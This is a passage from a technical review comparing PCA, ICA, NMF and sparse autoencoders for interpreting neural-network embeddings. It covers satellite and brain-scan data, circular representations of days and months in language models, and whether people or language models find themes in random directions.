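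Each interest's true direction is the average embedding of its products. Because averaging is linear, a customer's embedding is roughly a weighted sum of these directions. The researchers projected the embeddings into spaces of 16 to 128 dimensions and counted an interest as found if some component's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the interest's true direction.

PCA found at most 9% of the interests in any of these spaces. The true directions are not perpendicular, so PCA misses most of them for the same reason as in the two-feature example. NMF, run on embeddings shifted to remove negative values, found fewer interests than the SAE at every size.

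ICA was better than the SAE at identifying customers' interests but worse at recovering how the embeddings encode them. In the 128-dimensional space, the best ICA component for each interest picked out the customers who had it with an average precision of 0.75, compared with 0.53 for the best SAE component and 0.28 for the best single dimension. But fewer of ICA's writing directions than of the SAE's matched the true ones.

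In a second test, the embeddings came from a transformer trained to predict purchases. ICA found 59% of the customers' interests, compared with 95% for averaged product embeddings of the same size. The SAE found 97%, down from 100%. ICA's axes matched fewer interests even though most of the information about them could still be read out linearly. The best possible linear readout fell only from 0.85 to 0.78, where 1 means perfect agreement with the true interests. ICA may have done worse because the transformer doesn't simply add purchases together, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

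The test somewhat favours the SAE, because the researchers built the data from a few non-negative interests per customer, which is what an SAE assumes. Even so, the SAE often used several of its 300 directions for one interest. The median correlation between its components and the interests they matched best was about 0.35, and rose to about 0.70 after the researchers merged components with similar directions.

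### Satellite embeddings

Nobody knows the true directions in embeddings of real data, so researchers have to compare the methods indirectly. Benson and colleagues provide the most complete comparison of PCA, ICA, NMF and SAEs on one dataset. They used two public sets of embeddings, AlphaEarth (64 dimensions) and Tessera (128 dimensions), which represent each 10-metre square of land as a vector. Their tests covered about 100,000 patches from around the world, each 640 by 640 metres.

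They asked how much of the variance 16 components can explain, whether the components match classes on existing maps, such as water or cropland, and how far apart two places must be before their scores on a component are nearly unrelated. They called this distance the correlation length and defined it as the distance at which the correlation falls to about 0.37.

For the last question, the researchers computed how often a random pixel of a class scores higher on a component than a random pixel from elsewhere. Chance gives 50%. A component matches the class if the figure is at least 65% or at most 35%, since low scores can also mark a class. The researchers sorted the classes into 20 concept groups and counted how many groups each component matched for the raw dimensions, PCA and SAEs. For all the methods, they also counted how many of 159 map classes at least one component matched.

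| AlphaEarth | Variance explained with 16 components | Median correlation length | Median concept groups per component | Map classes matched by some component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw dimensions | 32.5% | 1,240 km | 12 | 147 |
| PCA | 69.6% | 200–270 km | 9 | 143 |
| ICA | 69.6% | 200–270 km | not counted | 128 |
| NMF | 68.4% | 200–270 km | not counted | 114 |
| SAE (Matryoshka type) | 97.0% | 20–33 km | 0 | 126 |
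| SAE with random directions | 77.5% | 23 km | 0 | 110 |

(The correlation lengths are ranges over PCA, ICA and NMF together, and over three types of SAE.)

PCA and ICA explain the same share of the variance, to within 0.001, because FastICA only rotates the axes within the subspace that PCA selects. The last column shows that the axes differ. Each method used all 64 components in that column, so PCA and ICA contained exactly the same information, but PCA had a matching component for 143 classes and ICA for 128. The gap was wider on Tessera, where PCA had a matching component for 123 classes and ICA for 94.

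Whether ICA or NMF matches more classes depends on the embeddings. ICA matched more than NMF on AlphaEarth, 128 against 114, but fewer on Tessera, 94 against 122. These results don't show that either method generally finds more meaningful directions.

Much of the SAE's lead over PCA comes from choosing different directions for each pixel. Benson and colleagues tested this by keeping the 16 largest of each pixel's 64 PCA scores, instead of always the first 16. This raised PCA's share from 69.6% to 88%, closing about two thirds of the gap to the best SAE's 97.3%. On Tessera, it closed half the gap.

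### Why the SAE components looked so specific

A typical PCA component matched nine concept groups, while 88% of the Matryoshka SAE's components matched at most one. This looks like strong evidence that the SAE separated concepts that PCA mixes. Benson and colleagues tested this interpretation with a control SAE whose 1,024 directions were random and fixed, so only the encoder learned.

The control did just as well, with 89% of its components matching at most one group. In both SAEs, most components matched no group (80% in the trained SAE).

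The SAE's low count was a result of sparsity, not of what the SAE had learned about the land. Suppose a component is active on a share q of the pixels in a class and on no others. A random pixel from the class then scores higher than a random pixel from outside it with probability q, and otherwise both score zero. If a tie counts as half, the figure is q + (1 − q)/2, which reaches 65% only when q is at least 30%. With 16 of 1,024 components active on each pixel, the average component is active on only 1.6% of pixels, so few components can match even one broad class, and hardly any can match several.

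The short correlation lengths have the same explanation, since the control had a median of 23 km. Training did improve reconstruction. The control left about 22% of the variance unexplained, compared with 2.7% for the best trained SAE. The trained SAEs also scored somewhat higher than the control on some other measures of how specific the components were, but the control reached most of their score.

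A more specific component can still be a worse detector. Benson and colleagues chose the most specific matching component for each of 13 concept groups. The chosen SAE components averaged 75% at separating their group from other pixels, while the chosen raw dimensions averaged 84%, although half of those dimensions matched eight or more groups.

The SAE's strongest components were related to PCA's. For five of the six leading principal components, the closest SAE direction was one of the six SAE components with the most weight, with cosines between 0.51 and 0.79. The closest of 1,024 random directions would typically have a cosine of only 0.41. An SAE component covers only one end of a principal component, so a PCA axis that contrasts two parts of the world can appear as a separate SAE component for each part. The researchers conclude that the strongest components mainly encode location,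 so a forest feature that exists on several continents may be split among them.

A similar partial agreement appears in language models. Liu and Han looked for the SAE direction closest to each ICA component in the same layer. They found that many components had a recognisable counterpart, but the two sets did not correspond one to one.

In *Emergent Symbolic Structure in Health Foundation Models*, Katuwal, Koparkar and colleagues (2026) show how much of the difference between PCA, ICA and NMF comes from the axes each method chooses. They took 256-dimensional embeddings from networks trained on heart and motion data from wearable devices, and extracted 256 components with each method. When they paired components from two networks one to one, ICA gave a few very strong matches and NMF gave many moderate ones. When they let each matched direction combine several components, the differences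 between the methods largely disappeared. This was guaranteed for PCA and ICA, because a full set of 256 components can be combined to give any direction in the space.

### Brain scans

The amount of data can also reverse the ranking of the methods. The clearest example comes from human brain scans rather than a neural network. *BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2025) decomposed fMRI scans of eight people who each viewed about 10,000 photographs. Each component was a pattern of activity in one region of the visual cortex.

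To test a component, the researchers took the 0.2% of images with the highest scores and checked what share of them showed a given concept, such as "open mouth" or "surfing". If the concept was rare, they multiplied this share by up to two. They called the concept interpretable if the result exceeded 0.5 for at least one component, so for a rare concept, just over a quarter of the top images could be enough. They repeated the analysis after adding about 120,000 images for which a separate model had predicted the brain's response.

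| Method | Concepts found with measured scans | Concepts found with predicted scans added |
|---|---|---|
| Single voxels (small volumes of the brain) | 42 | 86 |
| PCA | 20 | 78 |
| NMF | 19 | 61 |
| ICA | 11 | 207 |
| SAE | 104 | 219 |
| SAE and ICA together | 105 | 250 |

These are averages over the eight people, out of about 1,300 concepts. ICA rose from last place to a close second. The predicted scans could have helped by improving the components or by providing more images to search for top examples. In a separate analysis, Wasserman and colleagues fitted the components to all the scans but took the top examples only from the measured ones. ICA still found 10.4% of the concepts, compared with 0.9% in the main analysis with measured scans alone. PCA found 1.8%, barely up from 1.5%. This suggests that ICA gained mostly from better components, and PCA mostly from having more images to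 search.

This fits ICA's dependence on rare extreme scores, which take more data to estimate than variances do and which noise can easily produce. Predicted scans are also less noisy than real ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether ICA needed more data or cleaner data. Some of the structure ICA found may also come from the model that predicted the scans rather than from the brain.

The totals also depend on how many patterns each method produced, because more patterns give more chances to match a concept. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers counted roughly 9,000 interpretable patterns from SAEs in one person, about 6,000 from single voxels and 226 from ICA. The large number of single-voxel patterns helps explain why single voxels found more concepts than PCA or NMF did. ICA's 207 concepts are more impressive given how few patterns it had.

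Combining methods helped only when they had different strengths. In a comparison of pairs, ICA and SAEs together explained 2.1 percentage points more of the concepts than the better of the two alone, while combining PCA with NMF added nothing.

### An earlier comparison in image networks

Researchers who study image classifiers compared some of these methods before SAEs became popular. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that K-means clustering, PCA and NMF all solve the same factorisation problem under different constraints.

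The researchers applied the three methods to the second-to-last layer of three networks, separately for each of ten classes of photographs. In the table, a lower error means better reconstruction. The last column shows how much the directions changed when they used a different subset of images, and lower is also better there.

| Method | Relative error | Share of scores that are zero | Change between subsets |
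|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54–0.73 | 0% | 0.38–0.43 |
| K-means | 0.66–0.84 | 95% | 0.04–0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57–0.75 | 44–68% | 0.14–0.17 |

Fel and colleagues concluded that NMF offers the best compromise, and used it for the rest of their work. NMF's error was only 0.02 to 0.03 higher than PCA's, and its directions were much more stable. But the results in two of the table's three columns mostly follow from the methods' constraints. PCA must have the lowest error for a given number of components, and K-means must have the most zeros because it gives each input a single component. The stability result is more informative, since no constraint guarantees it. Near-ties between PCA's eigenvalues would produce the kind of instability that the table shows.

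They also point out that PCA, by design, leaves out features that hardly vary across the data. If every photograph in the "dog" class shows a dog's head, PCA on those photographs is unlikely to give the head a component, but NMF on uncentred data can include it. PCA's reconstructions of embeddings can also contain negative values, which the network's ReLU could never produce. By their measure of how far the reconstructions lie from real embeddings, PCA was clearly the worst of the three methods in one network, at 2.44 against 1.98 for NMF, but the differences in the other two networks were small.

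Two known limits of NMF affected the comparisons in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025). With as many components as dimensions, NMF returned the individual neurons. The researchers also left NMF out for EfficientNet because that network has negative activations, which NMF can't handle.

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) applies the same framework to most unsupervised methods for extracting concepts. Each method's constraint makes some structures easy to find and others hard.

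| Method | Assumption | Structure it favours | Structure it hides | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Directions are perpendicular, and those with the most variance matter most | Broad differences between inputs, and sums of features that point in similar directions | Features with little variance, and anything that all inputs share | One component adds several features together and the next contrasts them |
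| ICA | Scores are independent, and at most one is Gaussian | Properties that are rare but strong | Features that often occur together, and any features beyond the number of dimensions | It contrasts related features, or follows a few extreme inputs when data are scarce |
| NMF | Neither scores nor directions contain negative numbers | Parts that add up, including a background common to all inputs | Features that lower a neuron's value, and features that other parts can add up to | Many answers fit equally well, and with enough components it can return the neurons |
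| SAE | Only a few directions are active for any one input | Properties that are absent from most inputs | Properties that every input has to some degree | It splits one feature among several directions |

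## When PCA shows a wave or a circle, is it in the network?

PCA sometimes returns a component whose scores rise and fall like a wave along a sequence of inputs, or two components that together trace a circle. These shapes can appear even if the network contains no rhythm or clock. Dyer and Kording describe a 2023 result by Maxwell Shinn, who showed that smooth data produce wave-shaped components even when nothing in the data oscillates. Shinn called them phantom oscillations. Dyer and Kording also note that jPCA, which neuroscientists use to look for rotations in brain activity, can find rotations that do not exist.

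### Why smooth data give waves

Suppose the embeddings of "spring", "summer", "autumn" and "winter" all have length 1. The dot product of two neighbouring seasons is 0.5, and that of two opposite seasons is 0.2. For centred data, the matrix XXᵀ, which holds the dot products between all pairs of inputs, has the same nonzero eigenvalues as XᵀX, and its eigenvectors are the inputs' scores, up to scale. Here, after centring, the eigenvectors are

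(1, 0, −1, 0), (0, 1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1),

with eigenvalues 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. The first two components explain 44% of the variance each. Plotted against each other, they put the seasons at the corners of a square, in calendar order. The only ingredient was that neighbouring seasons are more similar than opposite ones.

The same happens with any number n of inputs on a ring, if the dot product of inputs i and j is some function g(i − j) of the distance between them. Then

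Σⱼ g(i − j) cos(2πkj/n) = λₖ cos(2πki/n), where λₖ = Σₘ g(m) cos(2πkm/n).

Cosine and sine waves of the same frequency are therefore both eigenvectors. The eigenvalue λₖ measures how much of frequency k the function g contains. If similarity declines smoothly with distance, g consists mostly of low frequencies, so the slowest waves account for the most variance. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives the same relation for physical systems on a grid whose statistics stay the same when the whole grid shifts. With enough samples, PCA on such a system amounts to measuring the average strength of each wave.

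Shifted copies of a single pattern also produce waves. If a bump f(t) arrives slightly early or late in each recording, by an amount s, then

f(t − s) ≈ f(t) − s f′(t) + ½s² f″(t).

For small shifts, the recordings differ mainly by a multiple of the bump's slope, f′, which is positive while the bump rises and negative while it falls. The first component therefore looks like one full wave, although each recording contains only a bump.

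### The path of a random walk

A random walk is an extreme case because its steps have no pattern. Each position is the previous one plus a new random step. When the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are almost perpendicular to one another. The squared distance between two positions is then roughly proportional to the number of steps between them, so similarity again depends on how far apart the positions are in the sequence.

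Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derive the result of PCA on a long random walk in many dimensions. The score of step t on component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n), and the component's share of the variance is 6/(π²k²), which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. A researcher who knew only these figures might conclude that the walk was nearly two-dimensional, although every step went in a new direction.

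Plots of one component against another also look orderly. If θ = πt/n, the first two scores follow cos θ and cos 2θ. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. Plotting the third against the second gives a curve that crosses itself to form a loop. Both are Lissajous curves.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared random walks with the path that a network's weights take during training. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, for 150,000 steps. In the middle of training, the PCA plots of the weights' path strongly resembled those of a random walk. The main difference was that the first component explained more of the variance, especially late in training, as it would in a random walk with a steady drift. An arc in such a plot is therefore weak evidence that training changed direction.

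*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applies this caution to its own plots of how small transformers change during training. The researchers treat a turning point as meaningful only because the networks' errors on unfamiliar inputs show the same trend. The path of a model's embeddings through a text needs the same comparison with a random walk.

### Circles that a model reads

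The best-known circles in language models represent days and months. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for them by grouping SAE directions with high cosine similarity, rebuilding the embeddings from one group at a time, and applying PCA to the result. In GPT-2, one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and others did the same for the months and the years of the 20th century. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first measured how strongly the group was active.

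They then tested whether models use these circles, using prompts like "Two days from Monday is". At the token for the day, they fitted a linear map from the top five principal components to a circle. They moved the embedding to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside that plane with its average over all prompts. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole embedding with the other day's. This intervention usually worked better than replacing all five principal components. When they moved the embedding to points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

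A circle alone would have been much weaker evidence. GPT-2 also has circles for days and months, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months, where guessing would get about 7 and 12 right.

Modular addition, or addition on a clock, provides a clearer case. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes a small network trained on this task, whose embeddings of the numbers form a circle in the first two principal components. Researchers fed points from all over this plane back into the network and recorded its output. The outputs divided the plane into slices, like a pizza. To add two numbers, the network averages their embeddings and returns the label of the slice that contains the midpoint. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. Both sums equal 4 on a clock, so the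 slice around 2 has the label 4. Here the circle explains how the network computes its answers, as well as how it represents the numbers.

### The same mathematics in ordinary text

Real circles and phantom waves can have the same origin. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months occur together in text, relative to how common each is, depends mainly on the time between them. They proved that word embeddings trained on such statistics have sinusoidal principal components. Months then form a closed loop, while historical years, which do not repeat, form an open curve. The predictions matched word embeddings and the internal embeddings of language models.

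The circle does not depend on sentences that mention two months. When Karkada and colleagues removed all the statistics on pairs of months, 1,000-dimensional embeddings still placed the months in the right order (they left out "May", which has other meanings). Words such as "ski" occur more often with some months than with others, so the rest of the vocabulary also contains information about the calendar. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to explain why language models place stars and other celestial objects on a sphere.

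PCA can produce a circle without a neural network. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) made a table of which common words appear in each passage of a collection of Wikipedia articles. PCA on the 12 columns for the months gave a circle. They also trained small autoencoders on 12 artificial features with cyclic correlations. A ReLU autoencoder learned the circle when it had fewer than six hidden dimensions. With six to ten, it arranged the features in opposite pairs, and with 12 the circle was gone. A circle can therefore be a way to fit features into fewer dimensions by using the correlations between them.

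The embeddings in a language model really can lie on a circle, so these results don't make the circle an artefact of PCA. They do undermine the inference that a model with circular embeddings does circular arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?". The months lie on a circle, but the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and then converts 14 to February. Neither step requires a wave of period 12.

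This is compatible with Engels and colleagues' interventions on the closely related Llama 3 8B. Moving a month around the circle changes which month the model uses as its input, but this doesn't show that the model adds by turning through an angle.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

If a circle represents time continuously, a point between two days should also represent a time. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" moved Mistral's embedding towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" moved it towards Sunday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found that they were small. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far.

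They also asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the day's embedding up to halfway to its neighbour along the circle changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, made the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. The embedding therefore encodes the time of day, but not through its angle on the circle.

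For sentences that leave the day uncertain, like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the embeddings stayed near the direction of one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle as the two days became more equally likely. These sentences did not fill the gaps between days on the circle either. When Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer embedding around the circle at constant speed, the model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle.

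The evidence on time and uncertainty is more convincing than the step-like output. The model's scores for the weekday tokens themselves caused part of the steps, and researchers do not yet fully understand why some regions of embedding space are less sensitive than others. Weekdays are also discrete, so a continuous property such as colour may behave differently.

### A helix in a network trained on atomic nuclei

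Kitouni and colleagues trained networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei, including binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. On the first three principal components, the embeddings of the neutron numbers form a helix. The researchers gave two reasons to think that these components were not phantom oscillations.

One piece of evidence was that the networks kept most of their accuracy when the researchers retained only a few leading components. This shows that the components contain information the network needs, but phantom waves could produce the same result. The first component of a random walk falls steadily from one end to the other, so it records every input's place in the sequence. A network could use this component to predict a smooth function of the neutron number.

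The other reason was that the components have a richer structure than smoothness would produce, including a split between even and odd proton numbers. This is a better argument, because alternation between even and odd is the fastest wave a sequence of whole numbers can have, and smooth data give that wave the least variance. The split also fits the physics, since a standard formula for binding energy has a separate term for whether the numbers of protons and neutrons are even or odd. But the split supports only the components that show it, so it is weak evidence for the slow turns of the helix.

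The best evidence for the helix comes from another experiment in the same work, in which Kitouni and colleagues fitted a helix to the embeddings and changed its shape. Stretching it along its axis shifted the predictions by a constant, and widening it sharpened the downward arcs in the predicted energies. The network's output therefore changes systematically with the helix's shape. However, they chose the most helix-like part of the plot by eye for the fit, and they did not compare the helix with another smooth curve through the same points.

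### The unit is a plane

When a network represents something as a circle, no single direction is the unit. If the seven days of the week are equally common and evenly spaced around a circle, the two eigenvalues for the circle's plane are equal, so PCA's axes in that plane are arbitrary. The table shows each day's scores on two perpendicular axes, the first pointing at Monday.

| Axis | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
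|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards Monday | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| At a right angle to it | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

The second axis is one of infinitely many through the circle, though someone could easily name it "midweek versus weekend". In a real model the spacing is slightly uneven, and that unevenness determines which axis PCA returns.

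ICA cannot split the circle into independent parts either, because the two coordinates constrain each other. If one is at its maximum, the other must be zero. Engels and colleagues test for this by rotating the axes through all angles and finding the smallest mutual information (a measure of dependence) between the two coordinates. If even the best rotation leaves strong dependence, the two dimensions probably belong to one feature. They also check that the plane isn't a mixture of two features that never occur together.

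Kurtosis does not help ICA choose axes within the plane of the circle. Suppose 1% of tokens are days and all the others lie at the centre of the circle. The excess kurtosis is then 1.5/0.01 − 3 = 147 along every axis in the plane. Such high kurtosis makes ICA likely to pick out the plane, but the axes it finds there will be arbitrary.

With more dimensions, ICA may split the circle into separate days. If the seven embeddings also differ outside the plane, so that none is a combination of the others, each day can have its own direction. The score along that direction is nonzero only for that day, or one token in 700, and has an excess kurtosis of about 695, so ICA finds these seven directions instead of the plane. Whitening also stretches the weaker dimensions until all the days are equally far apart. This removes the circle from the whitened space and leaves it only in the arrangement of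 the writing directions.

Methods with non-negative scores cannot represent both ends of an axis with one direction. Semi-NMF needs at least three directions to cover a circle centred on the origin, and which three it finds is arbitrary. Ordinary NMF has a similar ambiguity after the data are shifted to be non-negative. With three components, it needs a triangle that encloses the seven days of the week, and many triangles may fit. With seven components, it can use the days themselves, as Shafran and colleagues' sparse semi-NMF did when it found components for single days. This is a reasonable description if the model has seven separate states, but it leaves out their order. If the quantity varied continuously, adding components would only divide the circle into shorter arcs.

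### Checks for waves and circles

The series of frequencies is the easiest thing to check. The table uses formulas from Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein and from Karkada and colleagues to compare the random walk with a closed ring of many points whose similarity declines slowly with distance.

| Component | Random walk | Closed ring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61%, half a wave | 30%, one wave |
| 2 | 15%, one wave | 30%, one wave |
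| 3 | 7%, one and a half waves | 8%, two waves |
| 4 | 4%, two waves | 8%, two waves |

A circle needs two components with the same frequency and similar variance. Any smooth open path would give an arc made of half a wave and a full wave. Smoothness also makes variance decline steadily as frequency rises, so if one frequency has much more variance than this decline predicts, smoothness alone does not explain the excess.

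Surrogate data give a more exact comparison. The researcher generates random paths that are as smooth as the real data but have no cycle, and applies PCA to each. The surrogates should not copy every covariance in the data, because PCA would then necessarily return the same components for them.

Shuffling is easy to misuse. Reordering the rows of X doesn't affect PCA, so the circle remains and only its labels move. Shuffling therefore tests the order of the labels. Seven days can go around a circle in 360 different orders, if direction and starting point don't matter. The calendar order would therefore arise by chance once in 360 times, or about once in 20 million for 12 months. Passing this test rules out an accidental order, but a smooth path would pass too. In recordings over time, shuffling the time points destroys the smoothness along with any rhythm, so a random walk would easily beat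 the shuffled baseline.

For words, PCA on raw co-occurrence counts shows whether the circle was already in the text. An intervention can then test whether the model uses the circle, if the researcher also tries pushes of equal length in other directions. A plot of the circle alone would not have shown Gupta and colleagues that the time of day was outside it, and they needed that control to find it.

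## Can people name the components, and would they name noise as readily?

Few components trace a shape as recognisable as a circle. To interpret the others, researchers usually read the inputs with the most extreme scores and look for a common theme. A component with the top words "rumble", "booming", "roar" and "wail" might get the label "sound". This method is weak because the reader picks the theme after seeing the examples, so the label has not yet been tested.

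In an intruder test, the researcher adds one word from elsewhere to a component's top words and asks people to pick the odd one out. People can do this reliably only if the top words have something in common.

Automatic scoring uses a language model instead of people. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), a model reads up to 15 of a component's top-scoring passages and writes a short description. Another copy of the model then uses the description to predict which of 100 passages activate the component. Half of them do, so guessing gives 50%. In a variant called fuzzing, individual tokens are marked and the model judges whether the marks are in the right places. Vague descriptions can do well on the passage test because the inactive passages are random. For example, "legal text" would score highly for a component that responds only to the word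 "pursuant", since few random passages are legal.

### Intruder tests on word embeddings

Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, trained 512-dimensional word2vec embeddings, mostly on news and parliamentary text, and computed 512 components with each of PCA and ICA. Each question in their test showed the four most extreme words at one end of a component and an intruder from the top 10% of words for another component. One question for each end made 1,024 per method. Three people answered the questions for the raw dimensions and for ICA.

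| Who answered | Raw dimensions | PCA | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31% | not tested | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28% | 27% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | not tested | 51% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the language models saw each set of words in five different orders and had to find the intruder in at least three of them.

More of ICA's components have a theme than its 42% accuracy suggests, because many have one at only one end. If people recognise the theme at a share p of the ends and guess among five words at the rest, their accuracy is p + 0.2(1 − p). At 42% accuracy, p is about 27%, so just over half of the components have a theme if each has one at no more than one end. Some of the other components may be pure noise, since ICA returns as many components as the analyst requests, even if the data contain fewer sources.

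The raw dimensions are a better baseline than guessing. Training word2vec depends only on dot products between vectors, so rotating all the vectors together would fit the text equally well, and the axes are close to arbitrary. People still scored about 31% on them, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. ICA scored 11 points higher than the raw dimensions. Judging by GPT-3.5's answers, PCA's components were no easier to name than the raw dimensions.

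### An audit of 150 ICA components

Liu and Han tested this more thoroughly on language models. They sampled 50 ICA components at random from each of three models. For each component, expert annotators read the top examples in context and proposed a label. They then wrote prompts that should activate the component and similar ones that should not, and revised the label until it fitted. The annotators found a usable label for 142 of the 150 components and had high confidence in 127.

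One GPT-2 component got the label "Gaming language". It scored 21.5, the strongest of any component at the tested token, on a sentence beginning "Don't fight before dragon unless our jungler has Smite up". On a sentence with the same structure but no gaming, beginning "Don't leave before dinner unless everyone has arrived", it scored 0.2 and ranked 634th, so it doesn't simply respond to sentences of the form "Don't … unless".

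A second expert wrote new pairs of prompts to test the 127 high-confidence labels, and supported 121 labels, partly supported 6 and rejected none. The expert often narrowed the labels, in one case from "Scientific research, Citation" to the full stop after the title in a scientific reference. This expert had seen the original labels, so the check shows that they were defensible but not that two people would arrive at them independently.

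The audit covered only converged components, and only the side of each with the strongest example. Liu and Han report no matching audit of random or PCA directions, so we don't know how many of 150 arbitrary directions the same annotators would have labelled.

The annotators' full list of labels partly answers this question. Ten of the 150 components had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, so they were the closest to noise. The annotators could not label six of these, labeled three with low confidence and labeled one with high confidence. They labeled 126 of the other 140 with high confidence. They therefore did not find a theme in every component, but their viewer displayed each component's kurtosis, which may have influenced them.

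### Why easy names can mislead

The easiest components to name are often tied to single tokens. Liu and Han's high-kurtosis components, for example, tended to need little context. Of the 100 audited components in Gemma and Qwen, 32 needed only the token itself, and all 32 got high-confidence labels. Four others sometimes needed more than 11 tokens, and only one of those got a high-confidence label.

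A component accurately labeled "after" can be weak evidence of what the network has computed, because the word is already in the input and the residual stream carries information about it from layer to layer. Components that depend on a longer stretch of text are better evidence, but they are harder to name. A method can therefore raise its share of nameable components just by finding more detectors for single words. High kurtosis doesn't guarantee that a component can be named. One Gemma component with a kurtosis of 75 responds to apostrophes in a pattern that the annotators could not identify.

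Top examples can also produce a name that holds only for one collection of texts. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied sentence embeddings from the last layer of BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date, and those from novels described characters handling objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Across four collections, the researchers found an average of 2.5 different themes per neuron.

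The researchers attribute this to the shape of the embedding space. Each collection occupies its own region, where similar sentences lie close together. The top sentences along a direction come from the edge of the region and are often neighbours, so they resemble one another. Another collection has a different edge, with different sentences on it. In the Quora data, the most distant 1% of sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places, but the illusion persisted when the researchers removed them.

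Some directions did have a more general meaning. For each pair of neuron and word, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's value rose. It did for 23–30% of pairs within a single collection, where 1.7% would be expected by chance, but for only 1.9% of pairs in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would give for four collections, but the words involved were mostly common ones such as "can", "is" and "are". A component's label therefore needs testing on several kinds of text, and on moderate as well as extreme scores.

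### People name random directions too

Bolukbasi and colleagues also measured how readily people find themes in noise. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top examples or a random selection. The table shows how often both annotators found a theme.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both found a theme |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
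| Top examples of a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random selection | 29 | 14% |

The 14% shows that people sometimes see a theme in sentences with no reason to share one. Annotators differed widely, with one recording 40 themes in 25 sets and another 23 in 40. But seeing themes in unrelated sentences cannot explain the 82%. The top examples of a random direction do resemble one another, because they tend to be neighbours in the embedding space. A theme in the top examples is therefore evidence that the space groups similar sentences, but not that the chosen direction is special.

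These annotators only had to find a property shared by at least three of the ten sentences. Liu and Han's audit required labels to predict the scores of new prompts, so we can't infer from the 82% how random directions would do in it.

Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar comparison with automatic scoring. They trained SAEs with 73,728 directions on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. In one baseline, each writing direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. In a single run with 200 components from each, components from this baseline averaged 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. They conclude that good scores do not show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

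This baseline is only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction, while two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. More importantly, the labels describe which passages activate a component, and that depends on the encoder, which was free to learn. The experiment shows that good names are weak evidence about an SAE's writing directions, but not that people or language models name noise as readily as learned components.

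Another of their baselines comes closer to that question. It fixed the encoder's reading directions at random values and trained only the SAE's thresholds and decoder. About 30% of its components scored above 0.7. Random reading directions therefore get good names less often than trained ones, but often enough that a few impressive examples prove little.

### Names from an untrained network

Random directions in a trained network still benefit from what the network has learned about grouping similar texts, an advantage they lose in an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before training and with versions whose weights were replaced by random numbers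 of a similar size. As a control, they gave a token in a trained model a new random embedding each time it appeared.

In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The control points to the likely reason. In an untrained network, each word still has its own fixed starting vector, so a component can respond to that word and get an accurate label. Suppose an embedding is x = sD, with sparse scores s. Multiplying it by a random weight matrix W gives

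xW = s(DW),

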